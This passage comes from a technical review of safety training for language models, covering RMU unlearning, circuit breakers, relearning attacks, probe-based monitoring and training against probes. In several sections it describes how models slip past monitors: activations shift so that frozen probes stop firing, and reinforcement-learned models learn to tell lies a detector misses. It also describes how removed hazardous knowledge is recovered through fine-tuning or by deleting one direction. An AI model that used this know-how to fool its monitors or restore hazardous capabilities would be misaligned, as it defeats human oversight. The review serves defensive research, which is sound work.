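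| A new random vector with positive entries at each step | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| A new random vector centred on zero at each step | did not converge | – |
| At right angles to the original activation | 2.5 | 7.0 |

They conclude that the cosine loss is the most stable option. But the constant target failed only on Llama-3. On Mistral, it gave the lowest attack success rate of all the options, though the model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.5 for the cosine loss.

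It seems odd that a target that changes at every step should train better than a constant one, and that it should matter whether the entries are positive. The way the vectors are drawn may explain both. In RMU, each entry of u is uniform between 0 and 1 before scaling, as Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, specify. Zou and colleagues say only that their changing vectors were positive, but suppose they used the same recipe. Each entry then averages 1/2 and its square averages 1/3. For two such vectors with d entries, the dot product is about d/4 and each squared length is about d/3, so their cosine is close to

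(d/4)/(d/3) = 3/4.

Successive targets are therefore only about 41 degrees apart. Each target lies about 30 degrees from the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so they share a large component along that direction.

Suppose an activation a and a target r are both scaled to unit length. Their squared distance is 2 − 2a·r, which averages 2 − 2a·m over many targets, where m is the average target. If the targets have positive entries, m has length 0.87 and points along the equal-coordinates direction, so training pulls harmful activations that way. If the entries are centred on zero, m is zero, so the average loss is 2 wherever the activation points and favours no direction. Other ways of drawing positive entries change the numbers but not the conclusion. For instance, the absolute values of normally distributed numbers give a cosine of 0.64 between targets.

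The "changing" target that worked was thus probably a fixed anchor with noise added, so the constant target's failure on Llama-3 is poor evidence against fixed anchors. The failure more likely came from the constant target's length. Zou and colleagues say that the RMU loss needs extensive tuning of the target's length, and they describe a version that avoids this by scaling both vectors to unit length. If the changing targets used that version, the runs differed in scaling as well as in whether the target changed. Training toward a constant direction with unit-length scaling would separate the two effects.

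### Gathering harmful activations in one place

Circuit breakers let harmful activations scatter, and no term in the loss keeps them away from benign ones. Simko and colleagues add both requirements with a triplet loss, which compares an activation with one vector it should approach and another it should leave. For a harmful activation h that was originally at h₀, the loss is

max(0, d₁(h, p) − d₂(h, h₀) + m),

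where p is the average of the model's current harmful activations in the batch, d₁ and d₂ are distance measures that the developer chooses, and m is a margin. The loss is zero once h is closer to p than to its old position by at least m. With a margin of 0.5, for example, an activation 0.2 from p and 0.9 from its old position costs nothing. For a benign activation g that was originally at g₀, the loss is

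max(0, d₃(g, g₀) − d₄(g, p) + m′),

which keeps g near its old position and away from the harmful cluster. A further term keeps the model's output on benign text close to the original output.

Simko and colleagues present circuit breakers as a special case. Set d₁ to zero, d₂ to 1 − cos(h, h₀) and m to 1, and the harmful loss becomes

max(0, 0 − (1 − cos(h, h₀)) + 1) = max(0, cos(h, h₀)),

which is the rerouting loss. Setting d₄ and m′ to zero in the benign loss leaves only the distance from g to g₀, which is the retain term.

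RepBend, a 2025 method from Yousefpour and colleagues, is another special case. It replaces the cosine with ordinary distance from the old position and rewards harmful activations for being similar to one another. This corresponds to setting d₂ to that distance, d₁ to the dissimilarity among harmful activations, and m to a value so large that the bracket never becomes negative. The max then has no effect and m only adds a constant, so the loss keeps falling as activations move further away. Simko and colleagues say that RepBend therefore needs careful stopping, whereas a finite margin stops rewarding further movement.

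RMU's forget loss is a special case of the same formula. If p is the constant vector c·u, d₁ is the squared distance, and d₂ and m are zero, the harmful loss is ‖h − c·u‖². Both RMU and the triplet method gather harmful activations around a centre. The developer fixes this centre in RMU, but it moves during training in the triplet method. An experiment that changed only p would therefore directly compare a fixed anchor with a learned one. Simko and colleagues leave other choices of p to future work.

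They report that their method reduced attack success rates on Llama 3 8B from 29 to 5 percent for embedding attacks and from 14 to 0 percent for REINFORCE combined with GCG. They also trained the model against a module that perturbs its activations to produce harmful replies, so these figures don't isolate the loss's contribution.

### Relearning what the model forgot

Attacks on weights give different results. In a relearning attack, the attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the hazardous material and checks whether it also regains knowledge of the rest. *The WMDP Benchmark* already acknowledged that CUT doesn't prevent relearning.

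RMU doesn't prevent relearning either. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports attacks on several unlearning methods, including RMU, with hazardous biology questions. Some methods slowed relearning at low learning rates, but none stopped an attacker who tried enough different rates. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of fine-tuning restored 27 percentage points of accuracy to a Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with RMU and 30 points to one unlearned with Adaptive RMU. Scaling the target to the activation's length therefore didn't make the unlearning more durable. Some other models in the comparison recovered little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general abilities.

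The choice of direction doesn't seem to help much either. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes moving models' hazardous activations using various meaningful concept vectors instead of a random one. Whichever vector was used, fine-tuning on a few relevant examples restored the hazardous knowledge, and fine-tuning on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the hazardous knowledge.

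Training on outputs has no consistent advantage over fixing a target for activations, as RMU does. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains on outputs by lowering the probability of the forgotten answers. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the methods on fictitious facts by extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete a forgotten answer from a short opening. After ten passes of relearning, extraction strength was 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for the paper's own method. RMU did better than NPO on hazardous knowledge in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where biology accuracy returned to 49.8 percent with RMU and 66.7 percent with NPO.

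Xiao and colleagues unlearn a set of questions, fine-tune on 80 percent of them, and measure accuracy on the remaining 20 percent. The attack doesn't teach the answers to the remaining questions, so any recovery should come from knowledge that was still in the weights. They cite earlier work by Deeb and Roger, who found recovery rates above 88 percent with this approach.

The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Random guessing would score about 25 percent. MLP Breaking makes each MLP's output orthogonal to its original output, so the training target comes from a frozen reference, as in circuit breakers. CIR removes the most common patterns from the unlearning gradient before each update. SAM searches for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. MCU is Xiao and colleagues' own addition.

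| Method | Cyber: unlearned → relearned (%) | Biology: unlearned → relearned (%) | MMLU after unlearning: cyber / biology (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 52.8 / 45.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 49.3 / 46.5 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 64.1 / 63.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 64.7 / 63.5 |
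| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 61.8 / 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 65.0 / 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 65.3 / 64.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.7 / 64.5 |

On their own, neither RMU's fixed target nor MLP Breaking's reference-based target stopped models from relearning the removed knowledge. The RMU model relearned less biology, but its MMLU score had fallen by almost 20 points, so part of that resistance may come from damage to the model. With CIR added, both models kept their general knowledge, and the reference-based target resisted relearning much better on these two subjects. On a third dataset, about the dates of historical events, it did slightly worse than RMU. The two methods also act on different parts of the network, so the target may not explain the difference.

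### Why shared shifts are easy to reverse

Xiao and colleagues explain relearning through principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations on the forget set vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest. In every method they measured, including RMU, unlearning changed activations mainly along the dominant components, and relearning reversed those changes more fully than the changes along minor components.

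For example, suppose two hazardous passages have activations (10, 1) and (10, −1). If unlearning subtracts 10 from the first coordinate of both, an attacker who learns to add 10 back for one passage also restores the other. If unlearning instead swaps their second coordinates, restoring the first passage means adding 2 to its second coordinate. The same change moves the other passage from (10, 1) to (10, 3), further from its original (10, −1), so fine-tuning on one passage doesn't help recover the other.

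For an idealised model, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of a change that relearning undoes after T steps as

1 − exp(−kσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the component and k is a constant. If relearning undoes half of the change along one component in 10 steps, it needs 1,000 steps for a component with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation assumes that training changes activations in a simple linear way. For RMU, it also assumes a target that is small compared with the spread of the activations, although RMU works only if the target is longer than the activations. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

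The formula also helps explain an apparent conflict over distance. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole moved hazardous activations further than the usual optimiser did, and content unlearned with RMU then came back more slowly. The paper suggests that a longer shift takes more fine-tuning to undo. In the formula, doubling a shift doubles what remains after a given number of steps, so the attacker needs enough extra steps to halve it. How many depends on the direction of the shift. In the example, it takes 10 extra steps along the dominant component and 1,000 along the minor one.

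MCU (minor component unlearning) applies this idea by removing the average activation's direction and the dominant components from activations before computing the forget loss. If the dominant direction is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 1) enters the loss as (0, 1), so the loss doesn't directly push the first coordinate to change. To test the explanation, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead. On the cyber questions, accuracy after relearning was 31.6 percent with the dominant directions removed, 36.9 percent with middle-ranked ones and 37.6 percent with random ones. Removing the average's direction also matters, because when they left it in, biology accuracy after relearning was 35.4 percent, which is worse than not using MCU.

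MCU's benefit depends on what it is combined with. When added to plain RMU, it lowered relearned accuracy by only about one point on both the biology and cyber questions, and SAM did better than MCU on the cyber ones. The held-out sets contain only about 41 cyber questions and 29 biology questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. However, MCU reduced the gap between unlearned and relearned accuracy in all six further tests on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

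Xiao and colleagues then tested an attack that fine-tunes the unlearned model to match the original model's activations on 80 percent of the questions. With MLP Breaking and CIR, accuracy on the remaining questions returned to 35.8 percent for cyber and 31.8 percent for biology. With MCU as well, it returned to 28.7 and 28.0 percent. They describe this attack as a strictly stronger threat than ordinary relearning, but on the cyber questions it recovered less accuracy than relearning did for both models. The attack is also artificial, because an attacker who has the original model can simply use it. They did not run this attack on RMU.

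Other work suggests RMU would be vulnerable to edits to its activations. In a write-up of an undergraduate thesis, duahaulaplanh removed a single "junk direction" from Gemma-2-2B after RMU. This recovered 74.2 percent of the lost performance on the biology questions and 65.8 percent on the cyber questions, without fine-tuning. The original content must have survived alongside the added vector, which fits the title of a LessWrong post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. An attacker doesn't need to know u to find such a direction, since the average activation on hazardous text should point roughly along it.

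Extra training can slow relearning without changing the target. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after unlearning. In models trained with RMU, this stage reduced the recovery of forgotten knowledge but also slightly reduced other knowledge. It helped both when an attacker trained the model on the forgotten material and when a user trained it on harmless instructions. This suggests that harmless fine-tuning can also bring some knowledge back, which differs from the results in *Beyond Forgetting*.

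### What a monitor can still read

A scrambled activation is easy to detect. With RMU, the developer knows u and can monitor for hazardous content with one dot product. Circuit breakers don't send activations to a common destination, but Zou and colleagues found that the change was still clear. When they started a reply with the first words of drug-making instructions, the activations in Llama-3 turned sharply away from their original directions from layer 10 onward, and often became much longer, before the model had generated anything. They suggest training a probe to recognise this state, so that the system can stop the reply and explain why. Detection may come later if the user disguises the request. When they spelled the drug's name with hyphens, the activations in Mistral changed only after the model had started writing.

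Harmless requests can also trigger the signal. Dang, Hoang and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one of the wrong answers with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget set. Accuracy fell by 19.0 percent with RMU and 30.2 percent with Adaptive RMU. They compare the forgotten terms to backdoor triggers, because one harmless mention can set off the disruption. Longer target vectors made the problem worse. Adding small random noise to the retain targets during training recovered about a third of the lost accuracy for RMU and four-fifths for Adaptive RMU.

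The scrambled state also carries little information about the kind of harm. If RMU fully succeeds, a question about a virus and a question about malware have the same activation, so no probe at that layer can tell them apart. The triplet method's clustering also tends to blur such distinctions. Circuit breakers could preserve them, as in the quarter-turn example, but the loss doesn't guarantee this, and a probe trained on the original model would no longer work.

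*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU because nobody can interpret the changes it makes to the weights. The developer knows where the activations end up but not how the weights send them there. The paper instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, and clamps the features related to the hazardous topic. A developer can then inspect which features the intervention changes.

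If a probe can't recover knowledge from a model, that doesn't show the knowledge is gone, either. After CUT, linear probes picked the correct answers to the hazardous questions only slightly more often than chance. *The WMDP Benchmark* presents this as evidence that CUT did more than hide the information, but it also says that relearning still works. The probe results show only that the answers were no longer available in a simple linear form.

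Activations in earlier layers may still indicate the type of harm. Zou and colleagues applied their loss at layers 10 and 20, and activations at layer 5 stayed close to the original model's. A developer who wants both the protection and a readable record of the type of harm could therefore place a monitor before the layer where the scrambling begins.

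## Training against a probe or a latent perturbation

RMU and circuit breakers specify where harmful activations should go, or at least what they must move away from. A developer can instead take a detector that already works and train the model until the detector stops firing. The detector stays fixed, and the activations can move anywhere it does not flag.

### Three ways to satisfy a frozen probe

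In the earlier example, activations average (3, 1) on harmful text and (1, 1) on benign text, and a probe compares the first coordinate with a threshold of 2. The probe's score is z = h₁ − 2, which averages 1 for harmful replies and −1 for benign ones. A common training loss is

max(0, 1 + z),

which is zero once the score is −1 or lower. The harmful mean starts with a loss of 2.

The model can bring this loss to zero by no longer writing harmful replies, so that its answers to harmful requests also average (1, 1). It can also reach zero by shifting all its activations two units to the left, which puts the harmful mean at (1, 1) and the benign mean at (−1, 1), or by moving the difference into the second coordinate, with harmful replies at (1, 3) and benign ones at (1, 1). Only the first change makes the model safer. After either of the others, later layers can adapt to the new positions and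 produce the same harmful text.

A new probe would still separate the classes after either kind of evasion, with a threshold of 0 after the shift or the direction (0, 1) after the move to the second coordinate. A developer could therefore refit the probe during training, so that the loss rises again after each evasion.

### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 paper from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, tests this idea. The team started from Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developer never trained it to refuse. Both chat models comply with harmful requests. The team fitted probes at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 benign replies from BeaverTails.

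In each of 50 training steps, the model wrote replies to harmful and benign requests, and the probes scored every token. The gradient of the loss above then passed through the probes into the model's LoRA matrices. A second loss term kept the model's token probabilities on ordinary instructions close to their original values.

The team compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 probes that read nonlinear features of the activation and flag a token if any of them fires. They also compared three schedules for training the probes. Frozen probes never change, updated probes continue training from their current weights after each model step, and retrained probes start from scratch each time.

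The table shows harmfulness scores on 40 held-out requests, asked plainly or under the GCG and prefilling attacks. The scores come from StrongREJECT, an automated rating from 0 to 1 where lower is safer. The baseline is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred reply more likely than a rejected one.

| Training | Mistral: plain / GCG / prefilled | Llama: plain / GCG / prefilled |
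|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 / 0.52 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.34 / 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs of replies | 0.15 / 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.03 / 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs of replies | 0.11 / 0.30 / 0.27 | 0.59 / 0.08 / 0.76 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 / 0.37 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.32 / 0.41 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 / 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.13 / 0.14 |
| Linear probe, retrained | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.16 |
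| 16 nonlinear probes, frozen | 0.67 / 0.38 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.37 / 0.64 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, updated | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.07 / 0.07 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, retrained | 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.22 / 0.07 / 0.27 |
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | – | 0.09 / 0.10 / 0.59 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the models kept complying. Plots of the activations match the leftward shift in the example, with harmful and benign replies moving across the boundary together and staying separable. When the team updated the probes as the model changed, the linear probe rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, and harmfulness fell sharply.

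Refitting mattered more than the kind of probe. The 16 nonlinear probes did better than the linear probe when updated, but on Llama they did worse when retrained. Small differences in the table are unreliable: when the team scored the same updated Llama models again for another test, the plain-request scores were 0.35 and 0.13 instead of 0.22 and 0.05.

On Llama, the GCG attack lowered the starting model's score from 0.76 to 0.34, apparently because the added suffix made the replies less useful. The DPO-trained model's score of 0.03 under GCG therefore isn't good evidence of safety, since it scored 0.52 when asked directly. For a fairer comparison, the team trained Mistral with each method on the same pairs of replies. Training against updated probes balanced safety and ability better than DPO with small datasets, and about as well with 5,000 pairs.

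A model can also get a low score without refusing. In the selected models trained with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1 percent of replies. The trained Llama answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Other replies imitated compliance without usable content, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The loss specifies only where activations should not be, so it doesn't favour a clear refusal over a garbled answer. The models stayed usable on harmless requests, refusing at most 6 percent of 250 safe prompts that sound risky.

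The honesty results look cleaner. The team trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes for dishonesty at 16 layers. Its honesty score on 100 MASK prompts rose from 47 percent to 63 percent with one linear probe per layer, 70 percent with sets of nonlinear probes and 75 percent with sets of linear probes. The replies stayed coherent. For example, when told to write an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the trained model objected that the claim was false. However, the team picked the best training step using the same 100 prompts, which inflates the scores somewhat. All the reported honesty results use updated probes, so they don't show whether the gains depended on refitting.

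### What a fresh probe can still read

The team measured monitorability by fitting new linear probes to the trained models and testing them on 250 unseen examples per class. For harmfulness, the AUROC at the best layer was 0.85 to 0.90 after training with updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99 after, compared with 0.99 before.

The concept survived even though the loss kept targeting it, probably because the loss and the probes used different text. The team always refitted the probes on the same stored replies, but applied the loss to replies that the model wrote during training. A model can keep the loss low by not writing harmful text, and still represent such text as harmful when it reads it.

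The result is also limited as evidence for oversight, because the test texts were stored replies or replies from the original model. It shows that a fresh probe can detect harm in text from elsewhere, but the probe might miss the trained model's own harmful replies, which could be represented differently inside the model. The paper gives one example of a probe applied to the trained model's own text. The model had answered a request about bombs with a harmless recipe, and the probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The team takes this as a sign that the concept is still detectable, but the probe may have responded only to the word.

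Harmfulness was just as readable after training against frozen probes, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, so refitting improved behaviour but wasn't what kept the concept readable. However, on one set of prompts, Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 after training against 16 updated probes, and some later layers became harder to read with retrained probes. On MASK, where the honesty gains appeared, probes had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

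All these figures are for probes fitted after training. A 90-degree rotation suggests that a monitor fitted before training would work poorly afterward, although angles between probes can overstate such differences. A developer who trains this way will probably need to replace existing monitors.

The tamper tests gave mixed results. Removing refusal directions changed the harmfulness scores of models trained with updated probes by −0.03 to +0.07, while the same edit raised the original Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 0.09 to 0.76. But the probe-trained models hardly ever refuse, so the edit had little refusal to remove. The prompt attacks in the table were not adapted to the probes, and attackers who know about a detector can often get around it.

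Further training almost completely undid the safety gained from probe training. The team fine-tuned four of the probe-trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. The score of the model trained against 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, all the models, including the original, scored between 0.66 and 0.87. The team suggests, but has not tested, that fine-tuning easily overrides a small update to a model whose refusals had already been removed. Probe-training an ordinary chat model would show whether the weakness comes from the method or from the starting model.

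### Letting a probe judge finished replies

In the experiments above, the gradient runs through the probe, so each step moves activations in the direction that lowers the score. A developer can avoid this by using the probe only to rate replies and training on the text. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried both uses on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*.

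In the first experiment, the model was trained on toxic comments, with a frozen probe's toxicity estimate added to the loss. The share of toxic replies rose from 22 to 35 percent, only slightly below the 38 percent reached without the probe. In the second, the model wrote five replies to each prompt, a probe picked the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23 to 14 percent, or to 11 percent when a text classifier picked the pair instead.

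Newly trained probes detected toxicity better after probe-guided DPO than after classifier-guided DPO. Their AUROC was 0.926 when one probe had served as judge and 0.992 when ten had, compared with 0.770 for the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that when training rewards a model for distinguishing replies by the features a probe detects, the model has to keep those features. This is a hypothesis, and each result comes from a single training run.

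Work on reinforcement learning suggests the same conclusion. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even when its score is the reward, as long as no gradient passes through the probe. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can rotate a probe's direction while a refitted probe stays accurate, as happened in the harmfulness experiments. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations, mainly because they cost much less than an external judge.

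But blocking the gradient doesn't remove the incentive to deceive. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a case where people prefer a lie unless a detector flags it. They built 65,000 examples, each a question with a truthful and a deceptive reply, and trained a linear lie detector on 5 percent of them. For the rest, a simulated rater gave 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie.

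If a model lies indiscriminately and the detector catches a share t of lies, its average reward is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which beats the truth only when t is below one third. At t = 0.7, such a model would average −0.1. Yet models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lied in over 85 percent of replies once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 percent of lies. They must have learned which lies the detector misses, and their replies did pass the training detector with very high probability.

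These models could not have evaded the detector by changing their own activations, because it read the original model's activations and only labelled stored replies, from which a reward model then learned. They therefore evaded it through the wording of the text, which is a different problem from the shifting activations in the frozen-probe experiments.

Cundy and Gleave found three factors that decided between honesty and evasion:

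- **Detector accuracy.** With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, the GRPO model lied in 8 percent of replies. With one that caught 57 percent, it lied in 93 percent.
- **Exploration.** GRPO lets the model try several replies and rewards the ones that score well. DPO learned from stored pairs, and those models lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates.
- **Closeness to the starting model.** With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty for departing from an honest starting model brought lying close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90 percent of replies were undetected lies. The penalty mattered less when the detector caught 90 percent.

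The deceptive model also evaded the detector only partially. Many of its replies scored just under the detector's threshold but well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

The Zurich and Tübingen team also trained on replies that the model wrote itself, so the model could explore new kinds of text. Refitting the probe corrects for shifts in the model's activations, but it always uses the same stored replies, so it can't correct for kinds of harmful text that are missing from them. The harmfulness ratings suggest that the model didn't start writing such text within 50 steps, but longer training might give a different result.

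### Perturbations with fixed and free targets

Latent adversarial training (LAT) holds no readout fixed. It disturbs the model's activations so that it would comply with a harmful request, then trains it to refuse anyway. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, describe the methods in a common form. An inner step finds a perturbation ε and changes the activation h at one layer to

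h + λε/‖ε‖,

where λ sets the strength. An outer step trains the weights to give a refusal despite the perturbation, while keeping replies to benign prompts close to the original model's. The outer loss concerns outputs, so the model's geometry is free to change.

The methods differ in how they choose the perturbation ε. Targeted LAT starts from a chosen harmful reply and searches for the ε that makes that reply most likely. ReFAT needs no target text and instead pushes every harmful request against the refusal direction, using the reversed difference-in-means vector.

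Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that both approaches train the model against too narrow a range of failures, mostly direct compliance, while real jailbreaks also use role-play, code or other languages. Their October 2026 method fixes neither a harmful reply nor a direction. It learns many unit vectors v₁, …, v_K at an early layer. For each one, it measures c_k, the average change that the vector causes at a later layer across a batch of harmful prompts. The inner step maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix

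C = [c₁, …, c_K],

which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

The nuclear norm rewards vectors whose effects are large, consistent across prompts and different from each other. If a vector shifts one prompt by (2, 0) and another by (−2, 0), its average shift is zero and adds nothing to the norm. If two vectors both cause an average shift of (2, 0), the nuclear norm is √8, or about 2.8. If one causes (2, 0) and the other (0, 2), it is 4. The objective has no term for harm, but the model normally refuses these prompts, so a large change tends to replace the refusal with something else. The learned vectors elicited distinct kinds of harmful replies, including code and role-play.

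The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, in that order. The first column gives the average StrongREJECT score, here out of 100, over seven jailbreaks. The second covers CodeChameleon, which hides the request in code. The third gives the share of harmless but risky-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| Method | Average of seven jailbreaks | CodeChameleon | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
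|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 / 15.7 / 50.8 | 23.3 / 22.3 / 25.9 | 5.6 / 10.0 / 1.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 / 6.6 / 12.7 | 19.9 / 19.2 / 22.8 | 21.5 / 38.4 / 4.7 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 / 7.2 / 12.1 | 18.9 / 18.7 / 22.3 | 16.7 / 29.9 / 3.6 |
| Target-free LAT | 4.1 / 4.2 / 5.3 | 6.3 / 8.3 / 8.9 | 12.5 / 19.5 / 4.2 |

The two fixed-target methods perform similarly, and the target-free method leaves roughly half as much harmfulness as they do on Qwen and Mistral. On Llama, more than half of its advantage over targeted LAT comes from the CodeChameleon attack. Without that attack, the averages are 4.5 for targeted LAT and 3.5 for the target-free method. All three methods make the models refuse more harmless prompts. After targeted LAT, Llama refused 38 percent of them.

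Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity. On Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 learned vectors worked as well as training with all 512, and both beat targeted LAT with one perturbation at a time. This shows that a small, varied set is enough, but not that the target has to be free, because the targeted version used one direction while the free version used many. Targeted LAT with 64 different harmful replies, some in code and some in role-play, would separate the effect of diversity from the effect of a free target. The attacks in the table all work through prompts, so they don't measure resistance to fine-tuning or edits to activations.

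Layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT), from Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, is simpler. It adds noise in a random direction, scaled to match the activation's statistics, and trains the model to give its original reply anyway. For each training prompt, LAPT chooses a layer where noise had already made a model answer unsafely. After 20 training steps, Gu and colleagues blend the new weights with the old ones to preserve general ability.

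Gu and colleagues tested LAPT with the same kind of noise, at the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours. Average attack success fell from 57 to 22 percent in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 29 to 9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35 to 28 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After LAPT, the most vulnerable layer was a different one in all three models. In Qwen, it moved from layer 14 to layer 19. LAPT's scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because they used different attacks and did not compare LAPT with targeted LAT or ReFAT.

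### Training the boundary and leaving the weights alone

A developer can also reverse the arrangement, keeping the model fixed and training only the detector. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, do this with a method called SaP, for Safety Polytope. It learns a set of linear limits from replies labelled safe or unsafe. An activation counts as safe if it satisfies

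φ_k·f ≤ ξ_k for every k,

where f is a vector of sparse features computed from the activation, and training chooses the directions φ_k and thresholds ξ_k. The safe region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each side (facet) is one limit.

When an activation falls outside the region while the model is generating text, SaP searches for the nearest activation inside the region and substitutes it. Suppose the features are the activation's two coordinates, and both must stay at or below 2. An activation of (3, 1) exceeds the first limit and becomes (2, 1), one of (1, 4) exceeds the second and becomes (1, 2), and one of (1, 1) does not change. A fixed steering vector would move all three by the same amount.

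SaP reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 12.9 to 0.3 percent in Llama2-7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 percent in Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 percent in Qwen2-1.5B. MMLU scores barely changed. The training data included examples of the three most effective attacks on each model, so the test partly covered attacks seen in training. Under many attacks, Ministral's altered replies were also incoherent, much like Mistral's after probe training.

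An ordinary neural network classifier identified unsafe text in Llama2 more accurately than the polytope did (97.3 percent against 91.2 percent), but it was less useful for correcting activations. A detector can be accurate on the texts it has processed and still give poor directions for moving an activation. The same risk applies when a developer trains a model against the detector.

The learned limits are partly interpretable. Chen, As and Krause gave SaP no categories of harm, but some facets specialised anyway. One responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. Without the layer of sparse features, single facets responded to many categories. Many facets stayed inactive, so the number of limits is a poor measure of how many kinds of harm the model distinguishes.

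Because SaP doesn't change the weights, monitors fitted earlier keep working on activations from before the correction. For the same reason, the protection exists only while the correction runs, and anyone with the weights can leave the correction out. The Zurich and Tübingen team compared two uses of such boundaries on Mistral with the same data. Training the weights against the boundaries, and refitting the boundaries during training, gave a better balance of safety and ability than correcting activations during generation.

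## Fixing where a concept is stored but not how it is encoded

A developer can also choose which weights may learn a concept, or which input carries it, and let training determine the encoding instead of setting a direction in advance. Gradient routing reserves part of a network for one kind of data, which lets the developer delete that part later. Mancelle-3B, a language model from 2026, has a separate input for signals about what to write, and it learns how to respond to them during training.

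### Masking gradients

Ordinary training updates every weight on every example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so that each kind of data updates only the weights assigned to it.

Suppose a model computes (r + f)x, and the developer plans to keep the weight r and delete f. Initially r = 1 and f = 0, and fitting a biology example requires r + f = 3. Both weights have the same gradient, so ordinary training moves them equally, to r = 2 and f = 1. Deleting f would then remove only half of what the model learned. If a mask blocks the gradient of r, training moves only f, to 2, and deleting f returns the model to where it started.

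In one experiment, Cloud's team trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text and let the gradients for predicting "California" pass only through the first coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output vector for "California" aligned most closely with that coordinate, followed by the vectors for variants of the word, then those for "Oregon", "Colorado" and other places whose gradients the team had not masked. Adding a number to this coordinate made the model write about California. As in Sparse Concept Anchoring, the developer knew the direction before training, but here no loss term pulled activations toward it.

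Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and handles training text according to its label:

- Text labelled as hazardous passes through the whole network, but updates only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the other parameters learn to work without them.
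- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

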